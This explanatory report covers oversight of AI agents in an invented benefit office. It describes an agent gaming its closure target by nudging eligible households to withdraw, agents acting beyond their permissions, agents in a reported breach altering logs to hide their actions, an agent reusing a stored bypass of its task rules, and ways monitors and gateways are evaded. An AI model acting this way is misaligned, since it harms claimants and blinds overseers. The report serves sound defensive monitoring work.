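The agent's team might reply that the claims have become harder. This happens, for instance, when a local employer moves its staff to irregular hours. The office can test the explanation by separating the claims by type. Each claim's type has to come from the household's application form, because an agent that assigned it could label the claims it got wrong as "complex".

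| Type of claim | Correct at launch | Correct six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 230 of 240 (95.8%) | 202 of 225 (89.8%) |
| Irregular income | 52 of 60 (86.7%) | 62 of 75 (82.7%) |
| All | 282 of 300 (94%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |

The caseload has become harder, with irregular incomes up from 20% to 25% of the sample. The office applies the launch accuracy for each group to the new mix and gets 0.75 × 95.8 + 0.25 × 86.7 = 93.5%, so the harder mix accounts for half a point of the six-point fall. About 85% of claims would have to involve irregular incomes for the mix to explain the whole fall. The fall in accuracy for irregular incomes could easily be chance with so few claims, but the fall for regular incomes is about 2.5 standard errors.

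Claims can also get harder within a type, in ways the form does not capture. The office therefore sends a random tenth of new claims, 400 a week, to an agent with the launch instructions, and audits both groups. Because the split is random, the groups differ in difficulty only by chance. If the launch instructions still give about 94% and the new ones 88%, the new instructions are at fault. If both give 88%, the cause is the caseload or the underlying model. Rerunning last year's claims, for which the office already has the right answers, will help to tell which.

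*Gaming* here means raising the target by a route that does not serve the mandate, whether or not anyone intended it. It tends to leave patterns that a harder caseload does not. Closures bunch just before the deadline, closed claims come back soon afterwards, and the change begins on the date of a particular edit. A harder caseload would also normally slow the agent down. In this office, closures got faster even though the claims got slightly harder, and someone should have looked into that before the audit.

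### Claims that move out of view

The quickest way to find the missing households is to account for every claim that arrived. The table tracks one week's 4,000 claims over five working days.

| Outcome after five working days | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 2,764 | 2,930 |
| Refused by a caseworker | 200 | 200 |
| Closed because letters went unanswered | 125 | 146 |
| Closed as withdrawn by the household | 31 | 364 |
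| Still open | 880 | 360 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 |

There are 520 more closures, and 333 of them are withdrawals. The baseline had no condition on withdrawals. Its condition on unanswered letters never failed, because they make up 4% of closures in both columns.

The rest resulted from the agent's letters, which began, after one monthly adjustment, to suggest that households who could not send a document within three days might withdraw and apply again later. Each letter was polite and accurate, and the households chose to withdraw, so the agent broke no limit. A reviewer who read only the files would have passed these closures as correct. The reviewers identified the errors only because they telephoned the households and learned that they were eligible and still needed the money.

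Splitting the figures by group shows who was affected. Among households that the office contacts by email, 6% of closures are withdrawals. Among the fifth that it contacts by post, the figure is 26%, because most of the three days can pass before anyone opens a letter. The households contacted by post are likely to be older or poorer, and an overall average would have hidden their higher withdrawal rate. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting performance separately for different kinds of case. They also raise the problem of groups that nobody thought of in advance. An operator can audit such a group later only if it recorded the relevant fact, which here is the method of contact.

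When a household reapplies, its claim gets a new number and its five days start again. The office should therefore also measure the time from a household's first application to its first payment. A withdrawal and reapplication then count as one long wait, so the agent gains nothing from them.

The same logic applies to a system that decides whom to investigate, where the unseen cases are those it did not flag. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes one such system, Smart Check, which the city tried on welfare applications. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that did not include nationality, gender or age. Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, so the developers reweighted the training data until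 the difference nearly disappeared.

Amsterdam then tried the corrected system on live applications in 2023. It was still biased, but now it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, but the system flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigation. The city abandoned it. The pilot shows that a correction that works on past cases may fail on new ones, and that a city can find this out in months if it checks results by group and is prepared to stop. One pilot cannot settle whether a better model would have worked.

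### Canada's directive

Canada requires federal departments to check outcomes against the purpose of a programme. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems in use that make administrative decisions, or related assessments, about clients. It gives responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to another person the department's head names.

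Two provisions matter most here, both cited as they stood before the latest amendments. Section 6.3.2 requires processes for monitoring outcomes on a schedule, to guard against unintentional results and verify compliance with the programme's legislation. Section 6.5.1 requires the department to publish information on the system's effectiveness and efficiency "in meeting program objectives", whereas many rules would require only information on its technical performance.

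The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, in part to "enhance testing and monitoring", according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Systems that predate the amendments had until 24 June 2026 to comply (Etemad, 2026, *SCITUS*). A November 2024 government draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept both duties and extended the monitoring to unfair outcomes and human rights. Under the draft, departments would also have to record clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct the system. Departments must follow the adopted wording, which may differ from the draft.

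Neither provision prescribes a measure, a sample size or a frequency, in the earlier text or the draft. If the benefit office were a Canadian department, it could publish its 91% as evidence of efficiency, and might be tempted to present it as evidence of effectiveness too. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found a related gap in the directive, which did not properly evaluate whether a system would be used within boundaries based on programme objectives. An undated government page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists guidance on the reporting duty as "upcoming".

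Shen and colleagues examined an earlier version of the directive as a test of what experts can verify. They conclude that monitoring is relatively easy once someone has supplied a specific metric. Every method for detecting anomalies needs a description of what counts as one. The directive usefully makes a named official responsible for monitoring, but it lets the department choose the metric, and that choice determines whether the withdrawn claims are counted.

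### Late outcomes and new targets

One objection is that the outcomes that matter arrive too late. An eviction may follow a wrong decision by a year, and by then the agent has handled 200,000 more claims. Basir argues that governance after the event can never guarantee that a system stays out of unacceptable states, and that the only way to guarantee this is to restrict which states it can reach. His argument is sound where someone can specify the bad state in advance. For example, the office can stop the agent from recording withdrawals and leave them to a caseworker. But the office learned from an audit that withdrawals were a problem, and nobody can write a rule that blocks "closing the claim of an eligible household" without first knowing which households are eligible.

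Because some outcomes appear late, the office has reason to measure at several points in time. A fresh decision on a claim is available within a week, data on appeals and rent arrears within a few months, and data on evictions after about a year. The fresh decision is also a proxy for the later outcomes, so the office has to check it against them. Once a year, it can compare households whose claims the auditors found were decided wrongly with those whose claims were decided correctly. If the first group did not fall into arrears more often, the auditors may be looking for the wrong errors.

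The office can also limit the number of wrong decisions made while it waits. If it applies new instructions to only a tenth of claims for the first month, a six-point fall in accuracy produces 24 extra wrong decisions a week instead of 240. This also slows the roll-out of changes that turn out to be good.

The other objection is that the audit will become a target itself and be distorted as the closure rate was. According to Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant discuss alongside Goodhart's, the more an organisation uses an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will face to corrupt it. The risk is serious if the office starts paying its supplier by audit score, or adjusts the instructions each month to raise that score.

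However, a fresh decision on a random claim is harder to game than a closure rate. If nobody can predict which claims the auditors will draw, the only honest way for the agent to raise the score is to decide more claims correctly. The agent could still influence the evidence or the reviewers, but the office can watch both. It keeps the phone calls to households, moves reviewers between teams, and has the council's external auditor repeat 20 of the reviews each quarter.

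The office should also use the audit mainly to reject harmful changes. The monthly adjustments can still aim for faster closures, but the office rejects any change that lowers audited accuracy by more than chance would explain, and it does not rank versions of the instructions by their audit results. A measure used only to reject changes is under much less pressure than one that everybody is trying to maximise. Some pressure remains, because a manager who wants a new version approved will want it to pass the audit. The payments manager and the agent's team therefore see the overall results and the kinds of error, but only the review lead knows which claims are in the sample until the reviewers have finished.

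## Checking actions against the authorised limits

An audit of finished claims covers only results, so a correct £420 payment would pass even if the agent had read three neighbours' files while processing the claim. To detect this, the benefit office has to check the agent's actions against its authorised limits. The office can check some limits by comparing a single action with a list, but for others it also has to consider the agent's earlier actions.

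### Permissions granted, used and needed

The nightly comparison in the baseline finds permissions that go beyond the agent's authority, but it can't find approved permissions that the agent's work doesn't require. To find those, the office also has to know which permissions the agent uses and which ones its tasks need. The examples below are invented.

| Permission | Authorised | Granted | Used last month | Needed | Response |
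|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file of the current claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Read any household's file | No | Yes | Yes | No | Narrow it, and find out which files the agent read and why |
| Export the payment ledger | No | Yes | No | No | Remove |
| Reissue a returned payment | Yes | Yes | No | A few times a year | Grant on request |
| Query the new pensions database | Yes | No | No | Yes | Grant, before the agent looks for another source |

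Unused permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs on the code-hosting site) had more access than they needed. Agents now also work through these access controls, which were designed for staff and ordinary software.

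Past use of a permission is a poor guide to whether an agent needs it, because agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. In tests that the same paper cites, covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases. If an office removed every permission that its agent did not use last month, the agent would lose the ability to reissue returned payments but keep its access to every household's file.

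Need also depends on the task, so an operator has to estimate it task by task. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of an add-on that analyses a code repository and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is legitimate if the user asked for it to go there, but excessive if the user asked only for the analysis. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) proposes drawing up a plan once per task, using only the trusted objective and the list of available tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the plan has flagged. A malicious document can't add anything to the plan, because the planner never reads it.

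However, the plan may leave out legitimate steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent may discover that it needs a resource only after seeing intermediate results. If a household's letter mentions a second tenancy, the agent has good reason to look it up, but the plan would not include that step.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) recommends calculating an agent's permissions when it receives each task, on the grounds that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued. However, withholding credentials does not always prevent access, since the agent at the Medicare portal got in without one.

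To compare two sets of controls, an operator needs a measure of how much unnecessary power each leaves open. *Ajar* (2026) weights every call that a task does not need by the harm it could do, then calculates

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls the control allows ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls tested

A reversible read or draft within the user's own area has a weight of 1, a reversible action that affects a third party has a weight of 3, and an irreversible action within the user's own area has a weight of 9. Suppose the office tests 16 unneeded calls: ten reads of its own files, four shared links to outsiders that it could revoke, and two permanent deletions of its own records. Their total weight is 10 + 12 + 18 = 40. A control that blocks everything except the two deletions lets through only 12.5% of the calls, but its leakage, the share of the total weight it lets through,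 is 18 ÷ 40, or 45%.

A control that refuses every call has no leakage, so *Ajar* also measures *sufficiency*, the share of necessary calls that get through. The two figures measure what the controls would allow, whether or not the agent has tried it. Zhou and Zhang likewise want evaluations to cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour.

### What organisations report

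In August 2026 Enterprise Management Associates, a research and consulting firm, reported on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations. Only 34.2% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that another 37.6% relied on periodic reviews and 21.3% on standing permissions. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access necessary.

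The 65% combines the 29.2% of organisations where an agent's action had a measurable impact and the 35.6% where someone caught it before it did material harm. IT Brew presents the 29.2% as a share of the organisations with out-of-scope actions, but TechInformed gives both figures as shares of all respondents, and they add up to about 65%. TechInformed also notes that EMA did not break down the impacts by type or severity.

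EMA carried out the survey for Cequence Security, which sells products for controlling agents and so benefits from alarming results. The respondents came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. They reported what they knew of their organisations, and nobody checked the agents' logs.

In its report, EMA calls the widening gap between what agents' permissions allow and what their tasks need "the direct mechanism" behind the 65%. The explanation is plausible, but these percentages do not establish it. EMA would at least have to show that organisations with tighter permissions had fewer out-of-scope actions. Even that could mislead, because an organisation that checks every action will notice more violations than one that reviews permissions once a year.

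Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (April 2026), a survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, reports that only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. In EMA's survey, just over a third of respondents had no known out-of-scope action. The surveys asked different questions, and "never" is a stronger claim than "none known", so both results could be accurate. Neither survey gives a rate per action, which an operator would need to estimate its own risk.

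### Policies on paths

The simplest check at the moment of action is a list of approved tools, but it misses many violations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing infrastructure, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program should run. An agent can shut the program down with this approved tool by setting the number to 0. A gateway can catch this if it checks the arguments as well as the tool's name, but it can't catch a violation in which every call is acceptable and only the sequence breaks a rule.

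Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a general way to write rules about sequences. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- P is its path, the steps taken so far, each with a type, an input and an output.
- s\* is the action it proposes to take next.
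- Σ is the organisation's shared record of facts about all its agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

Before an agent acts, a *policy engine* calculates the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. It then lets the action pass, blocks it, or "steers" the agent, for example by pausing it and asking a person for approval. Identical inputs must always produce the same probability, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

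Access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. Its output doesn't depend on the path or the shared record, and usually doesn't depend on the content of the request either. Access control therefore can't stop an agent from emailing out a file it was allowed to read.

Instructions in a prompt change how likely the agent is to take each action, but they don't check its actions against the authorised limits. Suppose the instruction "never reveal tenancy details to a landlord" cuts such disclosures from one email in 100 to one in 10,000. An office that sends landlords 300 emails a day would still make a disclosure about every 33 working days, and nothing would stop that email from being sent. The instruction is well worth having, but the office can't count it as a barrier.

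When several policies apply to one action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃) …

Two policies that return 0.2 and 0.3 give a combined value of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. This equals the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Two policies that respond to the same suspicious fact will count it twice. Small values from many policies also add up. Twelve policies that each return 0.05 give a combined 0.46, which might be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the tools for managing it do not yet exist.

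In this framework, the organisation aims to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping expected violations within a fixed budget. If it aimed only to limit violations, the best policy engine would be one that blocked everything.

#### The information barrier

Kaptein and colleagues illustrate the shared record with the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential knowledge of pending deals from its traders. One agent works for the advisers and another for the traders.

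1. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal. It has permission, and the policy engine adds a marker to the shared record that this agent now holds deal data.
2. The advisory agent proposes to delegate a task to the trading agent. It has permission for that too.
3. The policy engine finds the marker, establishes that the task would cross the barrier, and returns 1. The request never leaves.

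Without the shared record, the trading agent's path would contain only an ordinary request from the other agent. Checking each agent separately would find nothing wrong, because the violation lies in their combined actions.

#### The tenancy file

The benefit office has a similar problem with a single agent. A tenancy file contains the household's previous address and its reason for moving, which a landlord has no right to know. The agent is allowed to read the file, because it needs the rent figure, and it is also allowed to email landlords. But the office does not want it to write freely to the landlord after reading the file, because the message could include something from the file.

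| Step | Proposed action | Access control | Path policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the tenancy file | Allow | Allow, and record "holds tenancy data" |
| 2 | Send the landlord the standard form asking for the current rent | Allow | Allow, because the wording is fixed |
| 3 | Email the landlord in its own words | Allow | Hold until a caseworker has read the message |

A cruder policy would forbid any contact with a landlord once the agent has opened the file. That would also block step 2, which is how the office confirms the rent. The exception for the standard form lets most of the work continue.

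The policy engine does not need to reread the whole path each time, because for this rule it only has to store whether the agent holds tenancy data and whether a caseworker has approved the message. If the agent keeps notes between claims, details from Monday's file could turn up in Thursday's email, so the record that the agent holds tenancy data must last as long as the notes do. Zhou and Zhang raise the same difficulty with stored copies, which can remain after an agent loses the right to read the original.

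#### How far to trust the scores

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper with no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's reference implementation. The product's scores rate severity because nobody yet has enough labelled runs to establish that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. An office can avoid this problem for now by writing policies that return only 0 or 1, as the tenancy rule does. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to take this form.

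The policies also depend on what counts as a step. If an agent writes and runs a program, and the record treats the run as one step, the program could read the tenancy file and email the landlord without either action appearing in the path.

The assumption that current agents do not plan ways around the checks looks weaker now than in March 2026, when Kaptein and colleagues considered it reasonable but fragile. According to The Indian Express, investigators of July's Hugging Face breach concluded that about a fifth of the agents had tried to alter their own logs to conceal their actions.

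### Evidence and approvals that expire

An example policy in Kaptein's framework blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless the path contains a human approval. Read literally, the policy would permit every later external action in the run after a single approval. A caseworker could approve a harmless email, and the agent could then rewrite it and send the new version.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a *Runtime Assurance Contract*, which specifies how an agent's authority should change during a task as the evidence changes. Under the contract, a reviewer's approval lapses if the context, rules, component, input or output they saw changes before the agent acts.

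The paper's main example is an agent preparing a medication order. The agent has permission for every call it makes, but its copy of the patient's medication list is out of date.

1. The contract requires fresh context. The old list fails that requirement, so the agent has to fetch the list again and may not place the order.
2. With the new list, the agent still needs a qualified clinician's approval. The contract sends the order for review only if such a clinician can respond within the deadline.
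3. If nobody can, the agent must wait in a safe state or stop. Silence never counts as approval.
4. If the clinician approves, the contract checks every requirement again before releasing the order.

Each requirement is a *hard gate* that returns pass, fail or unknown, and a single fail or unknown blocks the action. Zabolotnii contrasts this with adding up risk scores. In one vendor's introductory example, software quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. An 85% probability that the message asks for someone's password has a weight of 0.45, so it would add only 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38, which is not enough on its own to quarantine the message.

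A weighted sum can be made as strict as the gates. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that each occur alone in some case, the two always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Kaptein's way of combining policies also avoids the weakness, since v can never fall below the highest individual result. The contract makes useful additions to Kaptein's framework: unknown counts as failure, approvals expire, and a rule that needs a reviewer must account for whether one is free. It also limits how often the agent may retry.

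The tests support these additions only modestly. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short scenarios, each with the correct decision. The full contract matched all 18, a variant that accepted outdated checks and approvals matched 13, and a variant that assumed a reviewer was always available matched 16. Because Zabolotnii wrote both the rules and the answers, the results show only that the rules are consistent and that removing them changes decisions.

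Another test gave less encouraging results. A model from a different company, which had not seen the gates, wrote 124 cases of proposed changes to software files. The gates should have stopped 79 of them but let 35 of those through. After excluding faults in the test set-up and cases that the detectors were never meant to cover, Zabolotnii still counted 16 misses out of 62, or 26%. A strict rule for combining detectors can't make up for a missing detector. In a further simulated test, separately written software with the same features made the same decision as the contract on all 72 attempted actions. An operator can therefore adopt the requirements without this design.

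### Warning signs in a sequence of actions

The tenancy rule works because the office anticipated that sequence. The office can also watch for more general patterns that suggest an agent is exceeding its limits. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, described several to The Indian Express. The examples and innocent explanations in the table are invented.

| Sign | In the benefit office | What the check must store | Innocent explanation |
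|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal followed by another route | The file store refuses a file, and the agent asks a second agent for its contents | Refusals, and later requests for the same thing | The first route was out of date |
| Slow accumulation of access | The agent reads two files per claim in May and nine in September | Counts over months, across tasks | Claims now involve more people |
| An approved tool with a new purpose | The agent saves notes to itself as draft letters that it never sends | How the agent normally uses each tool | A household withdrew before the letter went out |
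| Several agents doing together what none may do alone | One agent reads tenancy files and passes details to another, which emails landlords | Links between agents' runs | The second agent needed only the rent |

Arora argues that a refusal followed by a second attempt should have been "a red flag, not routine background noise" at the Medicare portal. To apply this, an operator has to separate refusals from ordinary faults. An agent that repeats a query after a timeout is working as it should, but one that looks for the same data elsewhere after the file store has denied access needs attention, even if the second route is open to it. The operator can't tell these cases apart if the log records both the timeout and the denial as "failed".

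Accumulation is hard to detect because no single step looks important. Kaptein and colleagues note that fixed policies may never respond to a gradual change if every step scores below the threshold. The office has to compare months, starting from one it has examined, or it may accept an existing excess as normal.

Zabolotnii recounts a case in which an experimental agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent could save skills for later use, so it stored the bypass, and later rounds of refinement made it work better. A check on single tasks would have had to catch the first use, because after that the bypass was part of the agent's usual way of working.

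Arora cites the Hugging Face breach, which involved roughly 700 agents, as an example of joint action. In his view, none of the agents looked suspicious individually, and the danger was visible only across the group. If all the agents belong to one operator, it can link their runs through shared files, messages and delegated tasks. When two companies' agents work together, each company has only half of the sequence, and Arora says that good tools for this do not yet exist.

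Some systems look for unusual sequences without a list of signs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which learns what legitimate runs look like and flags departures from them. In two sets of benchmark tests, it stopped 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. With the same results at the office, Agent-Sentry would interrupt about 196 harmless claims a week. The approach also depends on the past runs being sound, because an agent that had always read too many files would not be flagged.

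### The Aegis tests

Aegis, a gateway described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), has results that appear to be the strongest for checks before an action. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Software on the agent's side intercepts each tool call and sends it to the gateway, which extracts all the text from the arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks. The gateway then applies the operator's own rules and allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review.

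The researchers tested Aegis on 48 attacks they selected from published techniques, including 11 attempts to smuggle commands into a database query, 11 to override the agent's instructions, and 8 to run commands on the operating system. Aegis blocked all 48. It also raised an alarm on 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing "or", which might appear in a search for claims that arrived on Monday or Tuesday. Attackers often use the same construction. An exception for one tool would remove most of these false alarms.

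The 48 attacks came from categories that the patterns were written to recognise, not from a random sample of the attacks an agent might face. The perfect score therefore shows that the patterns work as intended, but it cannot be used to estimate how many new attacks would get through. Yuan and colleagues say that the system may miss new attacks.

The test also provides little evidence that Aegis can stop actions an agent isn't authorised to take. A payment of £420 to the wrong household contains no suspicious text, and an email that revealed a family's former address in ordinary words would probably match no pattern either. Aegis examines the content of each call without considering the path. An operator can add its own rules, but the 48 attacks did not test whether such rules would keep an agent within a particular organisation's limits.

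The Indian Express reports that METR, an AI safety research organisation, found several ways a monitor that reviews single actions can fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer. The Aegis test mainly concerns evasion. Every attack in it went through the gateway, and Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls that bypass the software on the agent's side.

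The test ran on a local installation, and the 8.3 milliseconds do not include time for human review. When Aegis holds a call, it pauses the agent and waits up to five minutes for an answer. A caseworker in the benefit office needs six minutes to sign off a payment, so the office would have to extend the five-minute wait before using Aegis to enforce its £500 ceiling.

### Blocking and observing

The operator has to decide whether a check should stop an action or only report it. *Parallax* (2026) shows that stopping the last few attacks can mean blocking many legitimate calls. A system that reviews agents' actions blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls in its normal configuration. In its strictest configuration, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate calls. If the office's agent had 36% of its calls blocked, hardly any eight-step claim would finish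 without an interruption.

In a benefit office, a blocked call can delay a household's rent payment. Zabolotnii warns that a policy of refusing whenever something is uncertain can itself cause harm through delayed care, denied service and unequal access to scarce reviewers. These harms are easy to overlook because a log of prevented violations looks like success but omits the households that waited.

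The choice can be put as a comparison. Let p be the probability that a flagged action is a real violation, L the harm if it goes ahead, and D the harm of delaying a legitimate one. Holding the action is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × D, which means p > D ÷ (D + L)

Suppose the head of benefits judges that revealing a household's former address to a landlord is 200 times as bad as delaying an email by half a day. The office should then hold free-text emails that follow the opening of a tenancy file if more than 1 in 201 of them, about 0.5%, would reveal such an address. It reads the 600 sent last month and finds 12 disclosures, or 2%, so it holds these emails for a caseworker to check. There are about 30 a day, which takes an hour at two minutes each.

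When the agent reads more files than usual, the office lets the run continue and a reviewer looks at it the next morning. If an unnecessary read inside the office is only five times as bad as a half-day delay, the break-even probability is one in six, or 17%. Last month, only 3% of these flagged runs involved an improper read. Someone has to defend the figures of 200 and 5, because they are judgements that can't be obtained from logs.

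Kaptein and colleagues advise first running a new policy in *flag-only mode*, where it logs what it would have done but does not intervene, and testing it on a representative sample of runs. This is good advice for the file reads, but with the landlord emails, two weeks of live observation would have let several more addresses leak. When the harm can't be undone, the office should test the policy on past records, or hold the actions from the first day and relax the rule later if it is too strict.

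If an operator buys an agent as a service and the supplier provides logs but no way to intercept actions, the operator can only observe them. It can still limit the damage by restricting what the service can access, for instance by giving it no access to tenancy files.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a constraint can push agents towards unanticipated paths, and an agent with an unfinished task has good reason to try another route. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends pairing each tool that acts with one that only proposes the action. In the benefit office, an agent whose email was held would be told that it could submit the draft to a caseworker and move on to the next claim. The office would also have someone review the agent's next few actions after every refusal, because those are most likely to show whether it went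 around the limit.

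## Detecting changes in what the system is able to do

Checks on an agent's actions can't detect an ability the agent has never used or tried to use, because it leaves no log entry. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI's agent was probably already able to run commands on the Medicare server, but nothing in its record of the portal would have shown this.

The number of successful forbidden actions in a log equals the number of attempts times the share that succeed. Suppose the invented benefit agent tries something outside its limits in one claim in 100,000, or about twice a year. If 2% of attempts succeed, the office can expect one success every 24 years. If an update makes the agent almost eight times as likely to succeed, raising that share to 15.5%, the office can expect one every three years, and most years' logs would still show none. The number of attempts can then jump overnight, for instance because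 someone plants an instruction in a document or because the agent's usual route stops working. The office has to test the agent to find out beforehand how often those attempts would succeed.

### Where new abilities come from

| Source of change | Example in the benefit office (invented) | Where the office can look |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model update | The new release finds an interface that the old one overlooked | The version identifier in each reply; release notes |
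| A new tool or connector | A calendar connector also opens staff email | The nightly comparison of tools |
| Longer memory | The agent keeps an access key from one claim and uses it in another | The agent's stored notes |
| Code the agent writes for itself | A script that adds up payslips grows into one that downloads files | Saved scripts and their edits |
| Delegation to a stronger agent | A supplier's agent can search the web, which the office's agent cannot | Records of delegated tasks |

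The effect of a model update is hard to predict from the version number. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect conditions on the data that tools return, such as an expiry time or an identifier that they must copy exactly. On the same 33 tasks, successive GPT versions succeeded 23%, 71%, 49% and 75% of the time. The changes between versions were large, and one was a decline, so an operator could not have relied on each release being slightly better than the last.

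Add-ons can give an agent abilities that nobody wanted. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) cites an audit of the OpenClaw marketplace for agent add-ons, which found that 12% of the "skills" were malicious.

Code saved by one agent can also give another agent a new ability. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tests of how well a skill works when a different agent uses it. These tests measure reliability, but the office can use the same method to check whether one agent's script lets another do something it could not do before.

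### The inventory

The office needs a list of everything that could change the agent's abilities. A good starting point is the definition in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for retesting agents. It defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model (including its version and sampling settings) and the control logic that connects them. The office adds the agent's memory, its saved code and every agent it can delegate to.

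Each entry has an owner, a version and the date of its last test. Where possible, it also has a *version pin*, a setting that requests one exact release instead of the newest. Every night, the office calculates a digest of each prompt, script and tool description, and alerts the entry's owner if the digest has changed. The office cannot inspect the model, so it compares the identifier in each reply with the pinned version.

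The inventory should not rely on what an agent or its supplier declares. Many systems for coordinating agents use a published description of what each agent can do. Red Hat, which is promoting its own tool for checking such claims, points out that these descriptions are meant for finding agents and routing work to them, and that nothing enforces them. A description may also omit abilities that its author never tested.

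### Tasks just outside the limits

The office writes 200 test tasks that the agent is not authorised to do, in five groups of 40. The tasks are close to the agent's real work, because an agent that handles claims is more likely to come across another household's file than a power station's control system. In one task, a household asks for its rent to go to a new account, and the test measures how often the agent manages to change the bank details.

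The tests have to measure ability separately from willingness. An agent that receives the household's request under its normal instructions may decline, and the office then does not learn whether the agent could have made the change. For the test, the office therefore removes the instruction against the change, tells the agent to make it, and allows several attempts. The office records a refusal as "declined", because a refusal does not show that the agent was unable to do the task.

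Such a test needs the strict isolation that OpenAI's research environment lacked at the time of the Medicare breach. The office runs its tests on a copy of its systems with invented households, dummy credentials, no connection to the bank and no internet access. The copy should keep the live system's permissions and weaknesses, or the office will learn little about the live system.

The tasks stay the same in every run, so a different result points to a change in the agent. The office runs them after every change in the inventory, and once a month even if nothing appears to have changed. It also runs a set of ordinary claims, because an update can damage abilities the office needs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a "frozen" set of this kind, drawn from core work and past failures. An operator reruns it when the model, prompts, retrieval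 method or document collection changes, and checks for new errors or weaker refusals while allowing differences in wording.

Software engineers often save time by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect, which they find by tracing how parts of the program depend on each other. This does not work for a retrained model because, as *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains, the change in behaviour does not appear in the dependency graph. The office therefore has to rerun every test after a model update.

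Tests should also score the steps within each task. An agent that used to fail at the first step and now fails at the last has gained ability, even though its final score is still zero. *AgentEval* (2026), which scores steps separately, simulated six kinds of update and detected 94% of the regressions, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Tests of the final result alone needed four times as many cases for the same statistical power. In a pilot, however, only 8 of its 23 alarms were clearly genuine, while 12 were borderline and 3 were false, so people still have to check them.

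For tasks like changing bank details, ordinary code can mark the result by checking the test database. If a language model has to mark it, that model should be different from the one being tested. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested two copies of one model that worked in sequence. On 90% of the tasks where either copy failed, both failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap.

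### An update that the live logs miss

In this invented example, the provider releases an update and the office, which has not yet pinned its model, starts using it. Two weeks later, the live logs look normal. The agent still takes about eight steps per claim. The ceiling check held 797 payments, compared with 803 in the previous two weeks, and the file store refused 12 requests, compared with 14. No payment request named an unverified account.

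The test results are different:

| Group of 40 tasks | Successes, approved version | Successes, update |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a household over £500 in a week without sign-off | 2 | 3 |
| Read an unrelated household's file | 1 | 2 |
| Change a household's bank details | 0 | 14 |
| Use an access key left in a document | 0 | 10 |
| Get another agent to take a refused action | 1 | 2 |
| Total, out of 200 | 4 | 31 |

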